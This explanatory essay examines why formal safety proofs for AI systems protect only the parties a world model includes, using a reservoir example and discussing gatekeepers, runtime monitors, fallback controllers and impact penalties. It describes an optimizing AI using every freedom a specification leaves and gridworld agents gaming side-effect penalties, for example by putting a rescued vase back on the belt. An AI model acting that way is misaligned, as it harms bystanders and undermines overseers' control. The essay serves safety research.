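# Why formal safety proofs struggle to cover harms to unmodeled external systems

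## What a safety proof establishes and what it leaves out

Formal verification is the use of mathematical proof to show that a system meets a written requirement. Engineers have applied it to compilers and operating systems, and some researchers now want to apply it to artificial intelligence, particularly AI agents, which are programs that use tools to send messages, move money or change files on somebody's behalf. Such an agent can do harm well outside its task, such as to another firm's server, a river or a person who has never heard of it. Every proof of this sort is about a mathematical model of the system's surroundings, so whether it can rule out that harm depends on the model.

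The terms used here for AI safety proofs come from *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024), which names three parts. A world model is a mathematical description of the AI system's surroundings. A safety specification is a formal statement of which effects are acceptable, and it must be written in the world model's terms. A verifier is a program or procedure that checks whether the AI system, or its output, meets the specification in the model. Machine-learning researchers also use "world model" for the internal representation that an AI system learns in order to predict what happens next. *What Today's "World Models" Can and Cannot Tell Us About Safety* (Zou, 2026) points out that the assumptions and operating limits behind a safety claim often remain outside such a learned model. A proof has to include them because it uses them as premises.

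### A reservoir with a provably safe level

Take a controller that manages a reservoir. Its operators want the water level to stay between 20 and 80. Streams bring in between 3 and 6 units of water a day, and one unit of water raises the level by one. Each morning the controller reads the level x. It releases 2 units that day if x is below 50, and 7 units otherwise. With i for the day's inflow and r for the release, the level next morning is

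x′ = x + i − r

This equation, the limits on i and the rule for r make up the whole world model. The specification requires 20 ≤ x ≤ 80 every day.

The model doesn't specify which inflow between 3 and 6 occurs or how likely each one is. Computer scientists call this nondeterminism. The reservoir therefore has many possible histories. A trace is one complete history, the sequence of all levels and releases from the first day onwards. Leslie Lamport, in *A Science of Concurrent Programs*, counts a program as correct only if every possible execution has the properties its designers want. The lecture notes *Linear-time properties* express the same idea as Traces(S) ⊆ P, which means that every trace of the modeled system S is in the set P of acceptable histories.

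Testing cannot establish that, because even if inflow came only in whole units, a single starting level would allow 4³⁶⁵ different years, a number with 220 digits. A proof instead uses an invariant, a statement that holds in every state of every trace. We can establish an invariant by showing that it holds at the start and that no single step can break it. So we assume the level starts in range and consider any morning on which it is still in range.

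- If x is below 50, the controller releases 2. The level changes by i − 2, a rise of between 1 and 4, and ends somewhere from 21 to just under 54.
- If x is 50 or more, the controller releases 7. The level changes by i − 7, a fall of between 1 and 4, and ends somewhere from 46 to 79.

Both results lie between 20 and 80, so if the reservoir starts a day in that range, it also ends the day in it. The same reasoning applies to each following day, so the reservoir always stays in range, whatever the order of wet and dry days.

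A verifier is sound if it accepts only true statements, and a sound verifier would accept this argument, but "true" here means true of the model. To apply the result to a real reservoir, the operators must also assume that the model allows everything the real reservoir can do, and possibly more. Such a model is called a sound overapproximation. If a storm brings 9 units on a day when the level stands at 79, the level ends at 81. The theorem is still true, because it concerns inflows of 3 to 6, but it no longer applies to this reservoir. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) attaches the same condition to formal verification in general, which it says gives a 100% guarantee "given specified assumptions".

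### The village downstream

Now suppose that people in a village below the dam cross the river at a ford that floods on any day the controller releases more than 6 units. The village is an external system, meaning anything outside the controller that the controller's actions can affect, and it is also unmodeled.

The ford floods often. The level rises by at least 1 a day while it is below 50 and falls by at least 1 a day otherwise, so within about a month it settles between 46 and 54 and repeatedly crosses 50. Releases must match inflows over the long run, so 7-unit releases occur on one day in five with a steady inflow of 3 and on four days in five with a steady inflow of 6. The village floods even though the proof is correct and the level stays between 20 and 80 throughout, as proved.

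The engineers can quickly fix this by having the controller release 6 where it used to release 7. Nothing changes when the level is below 50. From 50 upwards, the level now changes by i − 6, which is between −3 and 0, so it ends between 47 and 80. The invariant still holds, and the ford stays dry because the controller never releases more than 6. The safety margin is slightly smaller, since a full reservoir with a steady inflow of 6 now stays full instead of draining. The difficulty was that the engineers lacked a fact about the valley, and once they have it, the proof is as easy as before.

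*The Limits of Correctness* (Smith, 1985) argues that proofs examine how a program relates to a model, and that there was no theory of how the model relates to the world. Smith's example is a false alarm on October 5, 1960, when the American missile-warning station at Thule, Greenland, indicated a large Soviet attack because its radar signals were reflecting off the risen moon. The people who assessed the threat disbelieved the alarm, partly because Khrushchev was in New York at the time. Nobody had proved the warning system correct, but Smith argued that a proof would not have helped, because both the program and the specification would have relied on a model that left out the moon. He wanted his colleagues to replace the word "correctness" with "relative consistency".

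Smith did allow that attempting a proof is useful, because it forces designers to set out their model explicitly. This can help outsiders too, since a villager who read the reservoir model would soon notice that it leaves out the village, whereas the same omission in an informal design might never be noticed. The safety specialist Nancy Leveson goes further than Smith about where the danger lies. In a column quoted by the blogger egdaylight, she attributes virtually all accidents involving software to unsafe requirements, which is a sweeping claim, though Thule fits it.

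### Entities, properties and routes

The village is missing from the model, as the moon was at Thule. Models can also be incomplete in ways that are harder to spot, because they already include every visible object.

Suppose the operators add the village, the river and the ford to their model but omit one property of the river, its temperature. The model records how much water leaves the dam but not how cold it is, and water from the bottom of a deep reservoir can be cold enough to kill the fish that the villagers catch. Smith's examples of missing properties come from traffic lights. Metal detectors under the road trigger the signals, and a bicycle contains too little iron to set them off. He also once saw a tractor caught halfway across a junction when the cross-traffic got its green light, because the lights were timed for faster vehicles.

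Or suppose that months of high water behind the dam raise the water table and flood the village's cellars. The model includes both the reservoir and the village but connects them only through the river, so it omits this route of influence. Smith describes a similar case, although there the unwanted influence ran into the system rather than out of it. An operator of the American warning system mounted a training tape of a simulated full-scale Soviet attack on a spare computer. When the main computer ran into trouble, the spare automatically took over, and for some tense moments the staff mistook the simulated attack for a real one.

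The boundaries between these kinds of omission are not sharp. An engineer could equally well describe the damp cellars as a case of a missing entity, the groundwater. The distinction still matters because the omissions affect a proof differently. When an entity or a property is missing, nobody can state the harm in the model's terms. For example, a model that measures only volumes of water has no symbols for "the fish survive". When a route is missing, the harm is easy to state, and the model allows a proof that it never happens. If the model has a variable for the state of the cellars but lets it change only when the river floods, "the cellars stay dry" becomes a theorem, as valid with the reservoir at 80 as at 20. Leaving out something the real system can do makes Traces(S) smaller, so Traces(S) ⊆ P becomes easier to prove, and the engineer gets no failed proof to signal the omission.

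### Specifying and proving

There are thus two questions to ask about "no damage to outsiders": can anybody specify it, and can anybody then prove it?

Software engineers laid much of the groundwork on specification in the 1990s. *Deriving Specifications from Requirements* (Jackson and Zave, 1995) separates a requirement, which is about the world outside the machine, from a specification, which describes what the machine does at the points where it touches that world. Facts about the world connect the two, and Jackson and Zave insist that developers write those facts down before relying on them. In the valley, the requirement is that the ford stays dry, and the connecting fact is that it floods only when the release exceeds 6. Developers need that fact to arrive at the specification that the controller never releases more than 6.

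Their example is a turnstile at a zoo. They first list the only events that their descriptions may mention: a visitor pushes the barrier, a visitor enters, somebody inserts a coin, and the turnstile receives a signal to lock or to unlock. The main requirement is that entries never exceed payments. The machine has no sensor for entries, so the developers have to restate this requirement in terms of locking and unlocking, using the fact that nobody can push a locked barrier. They define entering as pushing the barrier fully home, so a visitor who climbs the fence has not entered. A proof that every entry is paid for would therefore hold even if half the visitors climbed the fence.

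A general clause saying that the controller does not damage any external system cannot replace the list, because in a formal language "any external system" covers only those in the model. The first reservoir model contains no external systems, so the clause is true of it whatever the controller does. This is a vacuous guarantee, meaning that it is true but excludes no real harm. (A specification so strict that only an idle system can meet it is vacuous in the opposite way.) Smith showed how much people leave unsaid by imagining a contract for a refrigerator. The buyer would list temperature, power, cost and volume, but would hardly think to add that the refrigerator must not fling projectiles across the kitchen when the door opens. Human readers of a contract fill in such requirements using common sense, which a verifier lacks.

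Engineers can sometimes specify a safety property but not prove it, because no controller can satisfy it. Suppose the ford flooded at any release above 5 units a day. The engineers could specify that the ford must stay dry and the reservoir level must stay in range, but no controller could guarantee both. During 61 days of inflow at 6 units a day, a reservoir that releases at most 5 a day gains at least 61 units, which takes it past 80 from any permitted starting level.

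*Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) makes a related distinction in a scheme that requires an AI agent to supply a machine-checkable proof before each use of a tool. It sets two conditions that must hold before such proofs protect anything in the world. Fidelity means that the system's records remain a valid description of what is happening. For example, a ledger entry that shows a payment within budget does not establish that the service charged no extra fees. Adequacy means that the rules, applied to a faithful description, give the protection the parties want. The soaked cellars are a failure of fidelity because the model has them dry. The flooded ford is a failure of adequacy because the records of level and release were accurate but the rule did not protect the village.

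AI is reducing the work of writing formal specifications and proofs faster than the work of deciding what they should cover. Ciliberto and colleagues write that AI is removing the labor of writing specifications and proofs by hand, but that writing a contract that captures what the parties intend remains a substantial task. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) expects AI coding agents to make verification practical for infrastructure where it used to be infeasible, but only for those aspects of a system that people can define formally. *Containment Verification* (2026), which proves limits on what an agent's surrounding software lets it do, likewise covers only properties that can be expressed in terms of modeled actions and events. Easier proofs would have let the reservoir's engineers finish verification sooner, but they would still have verified the wrong specification.

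Some researchers respond by making the world model broad and cautious enough to include external systems. Others would limit how much an AI system changes anything at all, so that nobody has to list who might be harmed. A third group would prove only that the system's effects cannot escape a closed environment. Sceptics reply that all of these proofs need a model and don't cover whatever that model omits.

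## The case for proving safety against a model of the world

Developers judge an AI model's safety mostly by testing it, and the first argument for proof is that tests can miss problems. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that OpenAI spent months evaluating ChatGPT, yet users found ways around its safeguards within a day of its release. Test results also may not hold when conditions change. If a self-driving car covers a million miles without its test driver stepping in, it probably fails less than once in a million miles, but only until other drivers get used to such cars and start to drive more aggressively around them. Bridge builders once had a similar problem. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and a better theory of structures later brought the rate below 0.4% per decade.

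"Guaranteed safe AI" is a family of designs that would give AI systems a comparable theory. Nobody would have to trust the AI system itself, or even understand it. Dalrymple and colleagues argue that any safety method relies on some beliefs about the world, and that a world model at least makes those beliefs explicit, so regulators and outsiders can dispute them.

### From a proposal to a permitted action

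The designs vary, but a typical one works like this:

1. People write the world model and the safety specification, probably with help from AI.
2. The AI system proposes an output, such as a plan, a program or a setting for a machine.
3. The verifier checks whether that output meets the specification in the world model. It may search for a proof or check one that the AI system supplies.
4. Only an output that passes the check can affect the world.
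5. While the system runs, a monitor compares events with the model's predictions, and a simpler backup system takes over if they diverge.

Suppose the reservoir's operators replace their fixed rule with an AI system that picks the release r each morning to earn as much as possible from hydroelectricity. The level must end between 20 and 80 whatever the inflow. With an inflow of 3 it ends at x + 3 − r, and with an inflow of 6 it ends at x + 6 − r, so a release is acceptable exactly when

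x − 74 ≤ r ≤ x − 17

At a level of 60, the AI system may release anything from 0 to 43 units. The operators have the same guarantee about the level as before, even though they don't know how the system chooses the amount. The guarantee would hold even if the system were far cleverer than they are.

The village fares worse, however, if it is still missing from the model. The fixed rule never released more than 7 units. The verifier lets the AI system do anything that the specification doesn't forbid, and a system built to raise revenue may use all of that freedom. A release of 43 units would be about seven times what the ford can take. Dalrymple and colleagues warn more generally that a stand-in for harm may track actual harm well in normal use but stop tracking it once a strong planner optimizes against it.

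### Definition 3.1

The proposal's central definition, Definition 3.1, sets three conditions. The specification has to encode society's criteria for acceptable risk, ideally settled by collective deliberation. The verifier has to provide a quantitative guarantee that the AI system meets the specification with respect to the world model. The guarantee can be a proof, a bound on a probability or an estimate that converges on such a bound with more computation. Finally, the world model should include all potential future effects of the AI system and its environment that are relevant to the specification and, if feasible, conservatively overapproximate them.

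This last condition is demanding because it covers all future effects, not just those the engineers expect, but it is limited to effects "relevant to the safety specification". The first reservoir model meets it, because the specification mentions only the water level and the model includes everything that affects that level (as long as inflow stays between 3 and 6). The village doesn't affect whether the level stays in range, so the condition gives the engineers no reason to add it to the model. The only part of the definition that might protect the village is the requirement for collective deliberation, and only if somebody invites the villagers or at least thinks of them.

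An appendix gives a more formal version. With S for the set of world states, A for actions and O for observations, a world model is a function

m : S × A → P(Δ(O × S))

Here Δ means "probability distributions over" and P means "sets of". For each state and action, the model returns a set of probability distributions over the AI system's next observation and the next state. If the reservoir stands at 60 and the controller releases 7, the set contains every distribution over levels from 56 to 59. A policy is a rule for choosing actions from past observations, and a specification assigns each pair of policy and world model a number between 0 and 1. The verifier computes or estimates that number. A guaranteed safe system is a combination of policy, model, specification and verifier for which the verifier's result falls in a permitted set.

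The formal version has no equivalent of the condition about future effects. S is whatever set of states the modelers chose, and none of the four components refers to the world outside the model. Engineers therefore have to meet this condition, the most important one to outsiders, by investigation.

### Six levels of world model

Dalrymple and colleagues rank the ways of getting a world model from 0 to 5, by how much safety each would give if it worked. The right-hand column below applies this ranking to one external system, another firm's server that an AI agent might overload.

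| Level | World model | What it means for the server |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None. Assumptions stay implicit in the training data and the implementation | Nobody can tell what the system assumes about the server |
| 1 | A trained black-box simulator | The simulator may predict a crash, but nobody can inspect how |
| 2 | A machine-learned generator of causal models, which people test against models written by humans | Testers can write a model in which heavy traffic crashes the server and see whether the generator gives it enough weight |
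| 3 | Causal models that human experts audit in full | An auditor may notice that the server is missing |
| 4 | Models with a proof that they are sound abstractions of physical laws | Physics applies to the server, but somebody must still find out what it runs and who depends on it |
| 5 | None. The specification must hold in every possible world | The proof covers the server, but only for properties that no fact about the server could upset |

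Engineers have written adequate models by hand for aircraft controllers, where they know the operating environment or can control it. Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that this will work for systems that deal directly with human users, the world economy or sensitive ecosystems. For those, they suggest having language models write the world model as a probabilistic program, an approach that could reach level 2 or 3 and possibly 4.

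Learned models are especially prone to leaving out harms to bystanders. *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes information that suffices for a task from information that suffices for safety. Some learned models keep only what helps to predict reward, so the planner can't distinguish two situations with the same predicted reward, even if one contains a hazard. For example, an agent that downloads files for its user would get the same reward whether or not its traffic crashed the server, so predicting reward does not require its model to include the difference.

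Below level 5, moving up the levels does not remove the need for facts about outsiders. Dalrymple and colleagues note that even a perfect theory of physics would not settle whether a molecule is poisonous, because that also depends on facts about human cells that no physical law supplies. Level 5 avoids the need for such facts, but it can guarantee only properties that hold in every possible world. "The agent never sends more than 100 messages a day" could qualify because it concerns only the agent, but "the agent never crashes a server" could not, because in some possible world a single message is enough to crash one. One system may also mix levels, for example with a level 5 guarantee for its sensors and something much weaker for its dealings with people.

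### Gatekeepers

A gatekeeper is a device that lets an AI system act on the world only if a proof shows that the action is safe. Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) describe the most ambitious version in *Provably safe systems*. They build on proof-carrying code, an idea from the 1990s in which a program comes with a proof that running it will satisfy a given specification. Secure hardware would check compliance before allowing any physical action, an arrangement they call a provable contract. Without the required proof, a DNA synthesizer would not run, a drone would not take off, and a graphics chip would refuse to run a program.

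The argument for safety proofs relies on a proof being easier to check than to find. A proof may be too long for any person to follow, and only a powerful AI system may be able to find it, but a complete checker for one widely used proof language can be written in about 300 lines of Python. The people in charge only have to understand the checker and the specification. However intelligent an AI system is, it cannot prove a false theorem, so its motives don't matter.

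Tegmark and Omohundro also argue that safety requires proof. They start from Gödel's completeness theorem, which says that any statement true in every model of a set of axioms has a proof from those axioms. They infer that if a safety property has no proof, there must be a way to violate it, and a sufficiently powerful AI system may well find it. This argument is strong for a precisely defined computer program but weaker for a real valley. If we delete the upper limit on inflow from the reservoir's axioms, "the level never passes 80" no longer has a proof, because the axioms now allow a storm of any size. Whether the valley can have such a storm depends on its weather. The theorem guarantees a violation only in some world that fits the axioms, and that world need not be ours.

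Gatekeepers depend on sensors too. A gatekeeper can enforce a contract that allows a drone to fly only outside cities if it has the drone's correct location, but an attacker can fool a single camera with a false image. Tegmark and Omohundro therefore list trustworthy sensors among their open problems and suggest comparing readings from several. They also hope that networks of contracts will charge each participant for the costs its actions impose on others. This would help the village only if somebody had written its losses into a contract.

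### Allowing for ignorance

No advocate claims that a world model will be exactly right, and the proposal allows for error in several ways. One is to use many models, each with a probability, and check the specification against all of them. Another is nondeterminism, which is especially useful for modeling people. Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that anybody can build a model of human behavior that is both accurate and easy to interpret, so they would specify a set of possible behaviors for each person and require the proof to cover every one. The reservoir's engineers can assume that a villager could be at the ford at any moment and prove that the release never exceeds 6, without predicting when villagers cross the river. They still need to know that there are villagers and a ford.

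A footnote in the same paper shows how doubt about the model carries over to the guarantee. Suppose that the model is wrong with probability at most e at each step, and that somebody has proved that the system meets its specification in the model for n steps. Then we should believe that it meets the specification in the real world with probability at least

(1 − e)ⁿ

For e = 0.001 this gives about 0.90 after 100 steps and 0.37 after 1,000. Confidence of 0.99 over 1,000 steps would require an e of about 0.00001.

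The formula holds if e limits the chance of an error at each step given that the model has been right so far, because the chances of no error then multiply. If e limits only the overall chance of an error at each step, the errors could all fall in different possible histories, and confidence is only guaranteed to be at least 1 − ne. That minimum is still 0.90 after 100 steps but falls to zero after 1,000.

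For the inflow, the operators can estimate e from their records. If the inflow stayed between 3 and 6 for 3,000 days in a row, or about eight years, they can be 95% confident that e is below 0.001, provided the days are independent and the climate doesn't change. Showing in the same way that e is below 0.00001 would take 300,000 days of records, or more than 800 years.

Errors can't be counted for systems that nobody has listed. Nobody measures the soaked cellars, so the records contain no errors about them. The flooded ford is worse because it isn't an error of the first model at all, and e could be exactly zero while the village floods every other day. The closest thing to evidence would be a record of how often earlier models turned out to omit something important, and even that would include only the omissions somebody discovered.

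Dalrymple and colleagues also suggest short time horizons. The AI system runs for a fixed period, then shuts down or moves to a safe mode unless the verifier has approved another. Each proof is easier, and each guarantee is stronger because n is smaller. Short runs don't by themselves make a long deployment safer, because ten runs of 100 steps at about 0.90 each multiply to the same 0.37 as one run of 1,000. Safety improves if people use the breaks to correct the model, but to do that they have to hear about what has gone wrong, including from people outside the project.

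### Monitors and fallback controllers

A runtime monitor can catch some errors sooner. It compares sensor readings with what the model allows, and any mismatch shows that an assumption behind the proof has failed. The system then hands over to a fallback controller, usually a simpler one with a more modest goal. In Dalrymple and colleagues' self-driving example, the fallback controller has to maintain only a small core of the safety rules, and its world model rests on weaker assumptions about the surroundings. The car can't just switch off its controller while moving at speed, because it still needs to be driven.

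The handover to the fallback controller has to come early enough to keep the reservoir within its limit. If a monitor reads the gauges only once a day, the 9-unit storm lifts the level from 79 to 81 before the monitor can react. To stay within the limit through one such day, engineers must keep the level at 78 or below in normal operation, because 78 + 9 − 7 = 80. After that, the fallback controller has to release at least 9 units a day for as long as the storm lasts. This protects the reservoir but sends even more water over the ford. A fallback is safe only by its own specification, which may leave out the same people as the main one.

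Moreover, a monitor detects only deviations in quantities that it observes:

- The storm shows up, because the gauges measure inflow and the model says that inflow never exceeds 6.
- The damp cellars show up only if somebody has put a sensor in them. The model's prediction that they stay dry is false, but a monitor without a reading has nothing to compare it with.
- The flooded ford never shows up. The first model makes no prediction about the ford, so no reading from it could contradict the model. Even a camera trained on the river would make no difference until somebody gave the monitor a rule about what the picture should show.

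A verifier can sometimes flag missing knowledge before anything goes wrong. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (Delgrange, 2026) gives the example of a delivery robot that has learned about a warehouse mostly from its main corridor. The robot's model predicts that a rarely used shortcut is safe, but forklifts that the robot has never encountered drive there. Delgrange wants the verifier to mark such routes as uncertified until the robot has gathered more data. This is sensible, and a robot can easily count how often it has used a route. The method works because the shortcut is already on the robot's map. It would not flag an office below the warehouse where the robot's wheels disturb the staff, because the robot could record thousands of trips without ever observing the office.

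### What a definition of harm has to know

So far the specification has listed particular quantities, such as a level or a release. A general ban on harm seems to avoid the need for such a list, and Dalrymple and colleagues sketch one based on work by Sander Beckers, Hana Chockler and Joseph Halpern. Their version uses a causal model, a network of variables with equations that give each variable's value in terms of its causes. To work out what would have happened otherwise, we set one variable to a different value and recompute every variable that depends on it.

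In a simplified form, setting a variable X to x rather than x′ causes outcome o rather than o′ if o is what happened and o′ would have happened under x′. Two more ingredients turn causation into harm. Each outcome has a utility between 0 and 1, which measures how good it is, and the situation has a default utility, which represents what would be normal. An event X = x then causes harm if there are an alternative x′ and an alternative outcome o′ such that

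- the actual outcome o is worse than the default, and
- X = x rather than x′ causes o rather than o′, and o is worse than o′.

Suppose the controller releases 7 units one day and floods the ford, which would have stayed dry at 6. A dry ford has a utility of 0.9 for the villagers and a flooded one 0.4. Without the dam, the river would carry its natural 3 to 6 units a day and never flood the ford, so a default utility of 0.9 seems fair and the release counts as harm. If the natural river had flooded the ford on most days, the default might be 0.4, and the same release would count as harmless. The default also keeps the definition from counting every failure to help as harm. If the operators could have built the village a bridge and didn't, that choice leaves nobody below the default.

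The definition gives clear answers and lets people argue about a number instead of a word. But before anyone can apply it, the model must contain the village, an equation linking the release to the ford, the value villagers place on crossing, and the conditions they are entitled to expect. For another firm's server, the model would need to include what the server does, how much traffic it can bear, and how its owner would rank the possible outcomes, and the owner may keep much of this confidential. If the model omits the affected party, the ban on harm is vacuous. Dalrymple and colleagues present the definition as a starting point and call using it in a complex world model "to put it mildly, a challenge".

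### A bound on the probability of harm

Yoshua Bengio, a deep learning pioneer who co-wrote the paper, favors a statistical approach. It starts with many theories of the world rather than one, and uses Bayes' rule to give each theory T a weight P(T | D), its probability given the data D. The specification then limits the probability of harm.

We can derive the simplest bound of this kind in a few lines. Let h be the average probability of harm from an action, with each theory's prediction counted according to its weight. If the true theory has weight w and predicts harm with probability p, it contributes wp to the average. No contribution can be negative, so wp ≤ h, and therefore

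p ≤ h / w

If the average is 0.001 and the true theory has a weight of at least 0.1, the real probability of harm is at most 0.01. A more cautious rule blocks any action that is too dangerous according to even one theory with a weight above some threshold. This protects people as long as the true theory's weight stays above the threshold. The rule is attractive for bystanders because a single plausible theory in which the server crashes is enough to stop the agent.

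The bound rests on strong assumptions. The true theory, or one that makes nearly the same predictions about harm, must be among the candidates, and its weight must not be tiny. With w = 0.001 in the example above, the bound is 1, which excludes nothing. Each theory must also specify whether an outcome is harmful. Finally, someone must compute the weights. Exact Bayesian calculation is usually intractable, but Dalrymple and colleagues describe ways to approximate it, for instance with a neural network whose estimates should approach the correct weights as training continues.

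Omissions are a particular problem for the assumption about the candidates. If no theory contains the other firm's server, they all assign zero probability to it crashing. Their agreement looks like certainty, and more data won't change that if nobody measures the server, because D will contain nothing about it. A learner that invents new theories could do better than one with a fixed list, but only if its data contain some trace of the server.

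### What advocates claim and what they have built

Tegmark and Omohundro make the boldest claim, that provable safety is the only path to controllable artificial general intelligence. They don't claim that anyone can yet formalize "don't harm humans", but they argue that proofs can still do much for safety by guaranteeing properties that are easy to specify, such as that nobody can enter a computer without valid credentials. Dalrymple and colleagues present guaranteed safe AI as part of a portfolio that also includes testing and other methods. They expect early value from narrow products such as verified sensors, remote off-switches and chips that work only in permitted places, even if the more ambitious plans fail. Critics doubt that the method extends much beyond such cases.

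The largest attempt to put the idea into practice is Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme at the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government funding body. Dalrymple was the programme's first director. Innovate UK's *Safeguarded AI*, which announced the first funding call, said the programme aimed to combine scientific world models and mathematical proofs into a "gatekeeper", by which it meant an AI system that understands and reduces the risks of other AI agents. By April 2025, nine British research teams were working on applications, according to the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025).

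ARIA has since changed course twice. In November 2025 it cancelled a planned competition for a team to develop specialized AI for the programme. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that general-purpose models were improving faster than he had expected and would probably acquire the necessary skills anyway. ARIA moved £18 million from that work to software tools for modeling and proof. It then dropped the planned second phase of cyber-physical applications, in which software controls physical processes. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* explains that the programme had hoped to show a much safer way to deploy AI than an open chat interface, but rapid progress had disproved the hypothesis that high-risk AI might not become openly available.

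Nora Ammann, another author of the 2024 paper, now directs the programme, and Dalrymple advises it. In the revised plan of May 2026, *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann judges that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. The programme therefore concentrates on making society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity. ARIA has put £22 million into eight projects that test whether AI can help prove that production-grade software and hardware are secure. Their targets range from the containment of AI agents to code on millions of Android devices. The programme ends in late 2027.

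These decisions reflect the speed of AI progress and the politics of regulation, and don't show that the original architecture fails. But a general gatekeeper is no longer the programme's main goal. The new emphasis suits the method's strengths, because a software component has a far more definite boundary than a valley or an economy. The earlier application projects show how much work it takes to model wider systems. ARIA reports that one team, which studies pharmaceutical supply chains, interviewed more than 80 people in the industry while building its models.

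Published demonstrations likewise concern programs. In a talk also titled *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark described a small neural network that had learned to add binary numbers. An automated tool extracted the network's method as ordinary Python code, and he and a colleague used the verification language Dafny to prove that the method adds all numbers correctly, including those outside the training set. Tegmark (2025), in *Provably Safe AI*, reported that AI could write code together with a proof of correctness in 82% of test cases in Dafny, 44% in Rust and 27% in Lean. Those figures are from November 2025, and AI has become much better at proof since. His team was also working on a verified version of the messaging app Signal. The results support the advocates' prediction that proofs would become easy to produce. They don't test whether a world model can represent the outsiders an agent might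 harm, because a specification for addition doesn't involve any.

The revised plan addresses that problem more directly than the demonstrations do. Ammann writes that as AI takes over the search for proofs, trust comes to depend on the specifications and the assumptions around them, which people will have to audit carefully. She wants tools that expose hidden assumptions, and procedures that let the people affected by a system help decide which risks are acceptable. One form of specification in the plan would limit the probability of a harmful outcome relative to its probability if the system did nothing. Engineers would then not need a default utility for each party, though they would still have to say which outcomes are harmful. For scientific models of the climate or an epidemic, she suggests that the goal may have to shift from correctness to consistency, which is close to the change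 of vocabulary that Smith proposed in 1985.

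## The case for limiting impact instead of listing harms

The safety specifications described so far protect outsiders only if somebody thought to include them. The alternative is to discourage an AI system from changing its surroundings much. A robot that carries a box across a room would then lose points for knocking over a vase, even if its designers never thought about vases.

The idea comes from reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. An impact measure quantifies how much an action changes the world compared with a baseline, the state or course of events that counts as no change. Designers subtract it from the agent's reward or set a limit on it. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), Amodei, Olah and colleagues hoped that such methods would prevent, or at least bound, the incidental harm an agent could do, though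 not that they would replace testing. They also admitted that impact is only a proxy for harm to others, which is what people care about, since nobody needs to prevent a side effect that everyone likes.

### Measuring lost possibilities

In Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, an agent that takes action aₜ in state sₜ receives

r(sₜ, aₜ) − β · d(sₜ₊₁; s′ₜ₊₁)

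Here r is the reward for the task, sₜ₊₁ is the state that follows, and s′ₜ₊₁ is the baseline state for the same moment. The function d measures how far sₜ₊₁ deviates from s′ₜ₊₁, and β sets the weight of the penalty. An agent told to make an omelette can still break eggs, because the reward for the omelette outweighs the penalty. If the agent is told to cross a room, it will walk around a vase, because the detour barely reduces its reward.

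A simple choice of d is the difficulty of getting back to the baseline. But an agent that has broken one vase can never get back, so it would pay nothing more for breaking another hundred. Relative reachability instead measures how many possibilities the agent has lost:

d(sₜ; s′ₜ) = (1/|S|) Σ max(R(s′ₜ; s) − R(sₜ; s), 0)

The sum runs over every state s in the model's set of states S, which has |S| members. R(x; y) measures how easily the agent can get from x to y. If the quickest route takes n steps, R(x; y) is γᵣⁿ, where γᵣ is a discount factor no greater than 1. If there is no route, it is 0. When transitions are random, R is the expected value under the best policy. Taking the maximum with 0 means that only losses of reachability count.

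Suppose a model of the reservoir has four states, based on whether the water level is high or low and whether the fish downstream are alive or dead. The controller then releases cold water from the bottom of the reservoir, which permanently kills off the fish. Without that release, it could still have reached all four states, but now it can reach only the two with dead fish. With γᵣ = 1, the penalty is (0 + 0 + 1 + 1)/4 = 0.5, and the engineers never had to specify that dead fish are bad. But if the model includes only the water level, both of its states are still reachable and the penalty is 0.

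### Choosing a baseline

The obvious baseline is the starting state, the world as it was when the agent began, but it gives the agent a reason to block changes that other people make. Krakovna and colleagues demonstrated this in a gridworld, a small simulated world made of squares, that represents a sushi restaurant. A conveyor belt carries a dish to a hungry customer, and the agent can reach its goal just as quickly whether or not it interferes. Nobody can restore a dish once the customer has eaten it, so agents with a relative reachability penalty measured from this baseline took the sushi off the belt. They scored 0 on a scale where 1 is the best possible behavior, while an agent with no penalty scored 0.8. In the valley, a controller with this baseline would have a reason to wash away the footings of a bridge the villagers had begun to build.

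The inaction baseline is the world as it would have been if the agent had never acted. Other people's changes happen in that world too, so the agent isn't penalized for them. But penalizing deviations from this baseline may lead the agent to undo the good it was built to do. In another gridworld, agents earned a reward for taking a vase off a belt before the vase fell off the end and broke. The vase breaks in the baseline, so an intact vase counts as a lasting deviation. With γᵣ = 0.99, the agents collected their reward and then put the vase back on the belt. A controller rewarded for holding back a flood could likewise collect its reward and then release the water.

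The stepwise inaction baseline compares each action with doing nothing at that moment. The agent is penalized for each change once, when it acts, and gains nothing by undoing it. But some effects are delayed. A vase placed on a conveyor belt is still intact a moment later, even if it will break when it reaches the end. Krakovna and colleagues therefore compare two simulated futures, one with the action and one without, in which the agent does nothing more.

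A problem remains where doing nothing is dangerous. A driver who does nothing on a winding road will crash and spill any coffee in the car, so an agent driving it would not be penalized for spilling the coffee. Similarly, once the reservoir's level is above 77, keeping the gates shut for a day takes it past 80 whatever the inflow. The controller could then cause, without penalty, any damage that the overflow would have caused anyway.

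With the stepwise baseline, relative reachability scored close to 1 in both of these gridworlds and in a third, where the agent had to avoid pushing a box into a corner. This shows that the design can work, but for each world the researchers tried eight values of β and kept the one that scored best on a measure of true performance that the agent could not observe. Engineers in the valley could not choose β this way for a harm that nobody has thought of, because no such measure exists for it.

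### Attainable utility in the valley

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation*, measure impact by goals instead of states. The designers choose some auxiliary goals, which the agent is not supposed to pursue, and penalize any action that changes how well it could pursue them. Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, use an averaged version:

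R_AUP(s, a) = R(s, a) − (λ/|G|) Σ |Q_g(s, a) − Q_g(s, ∅)|

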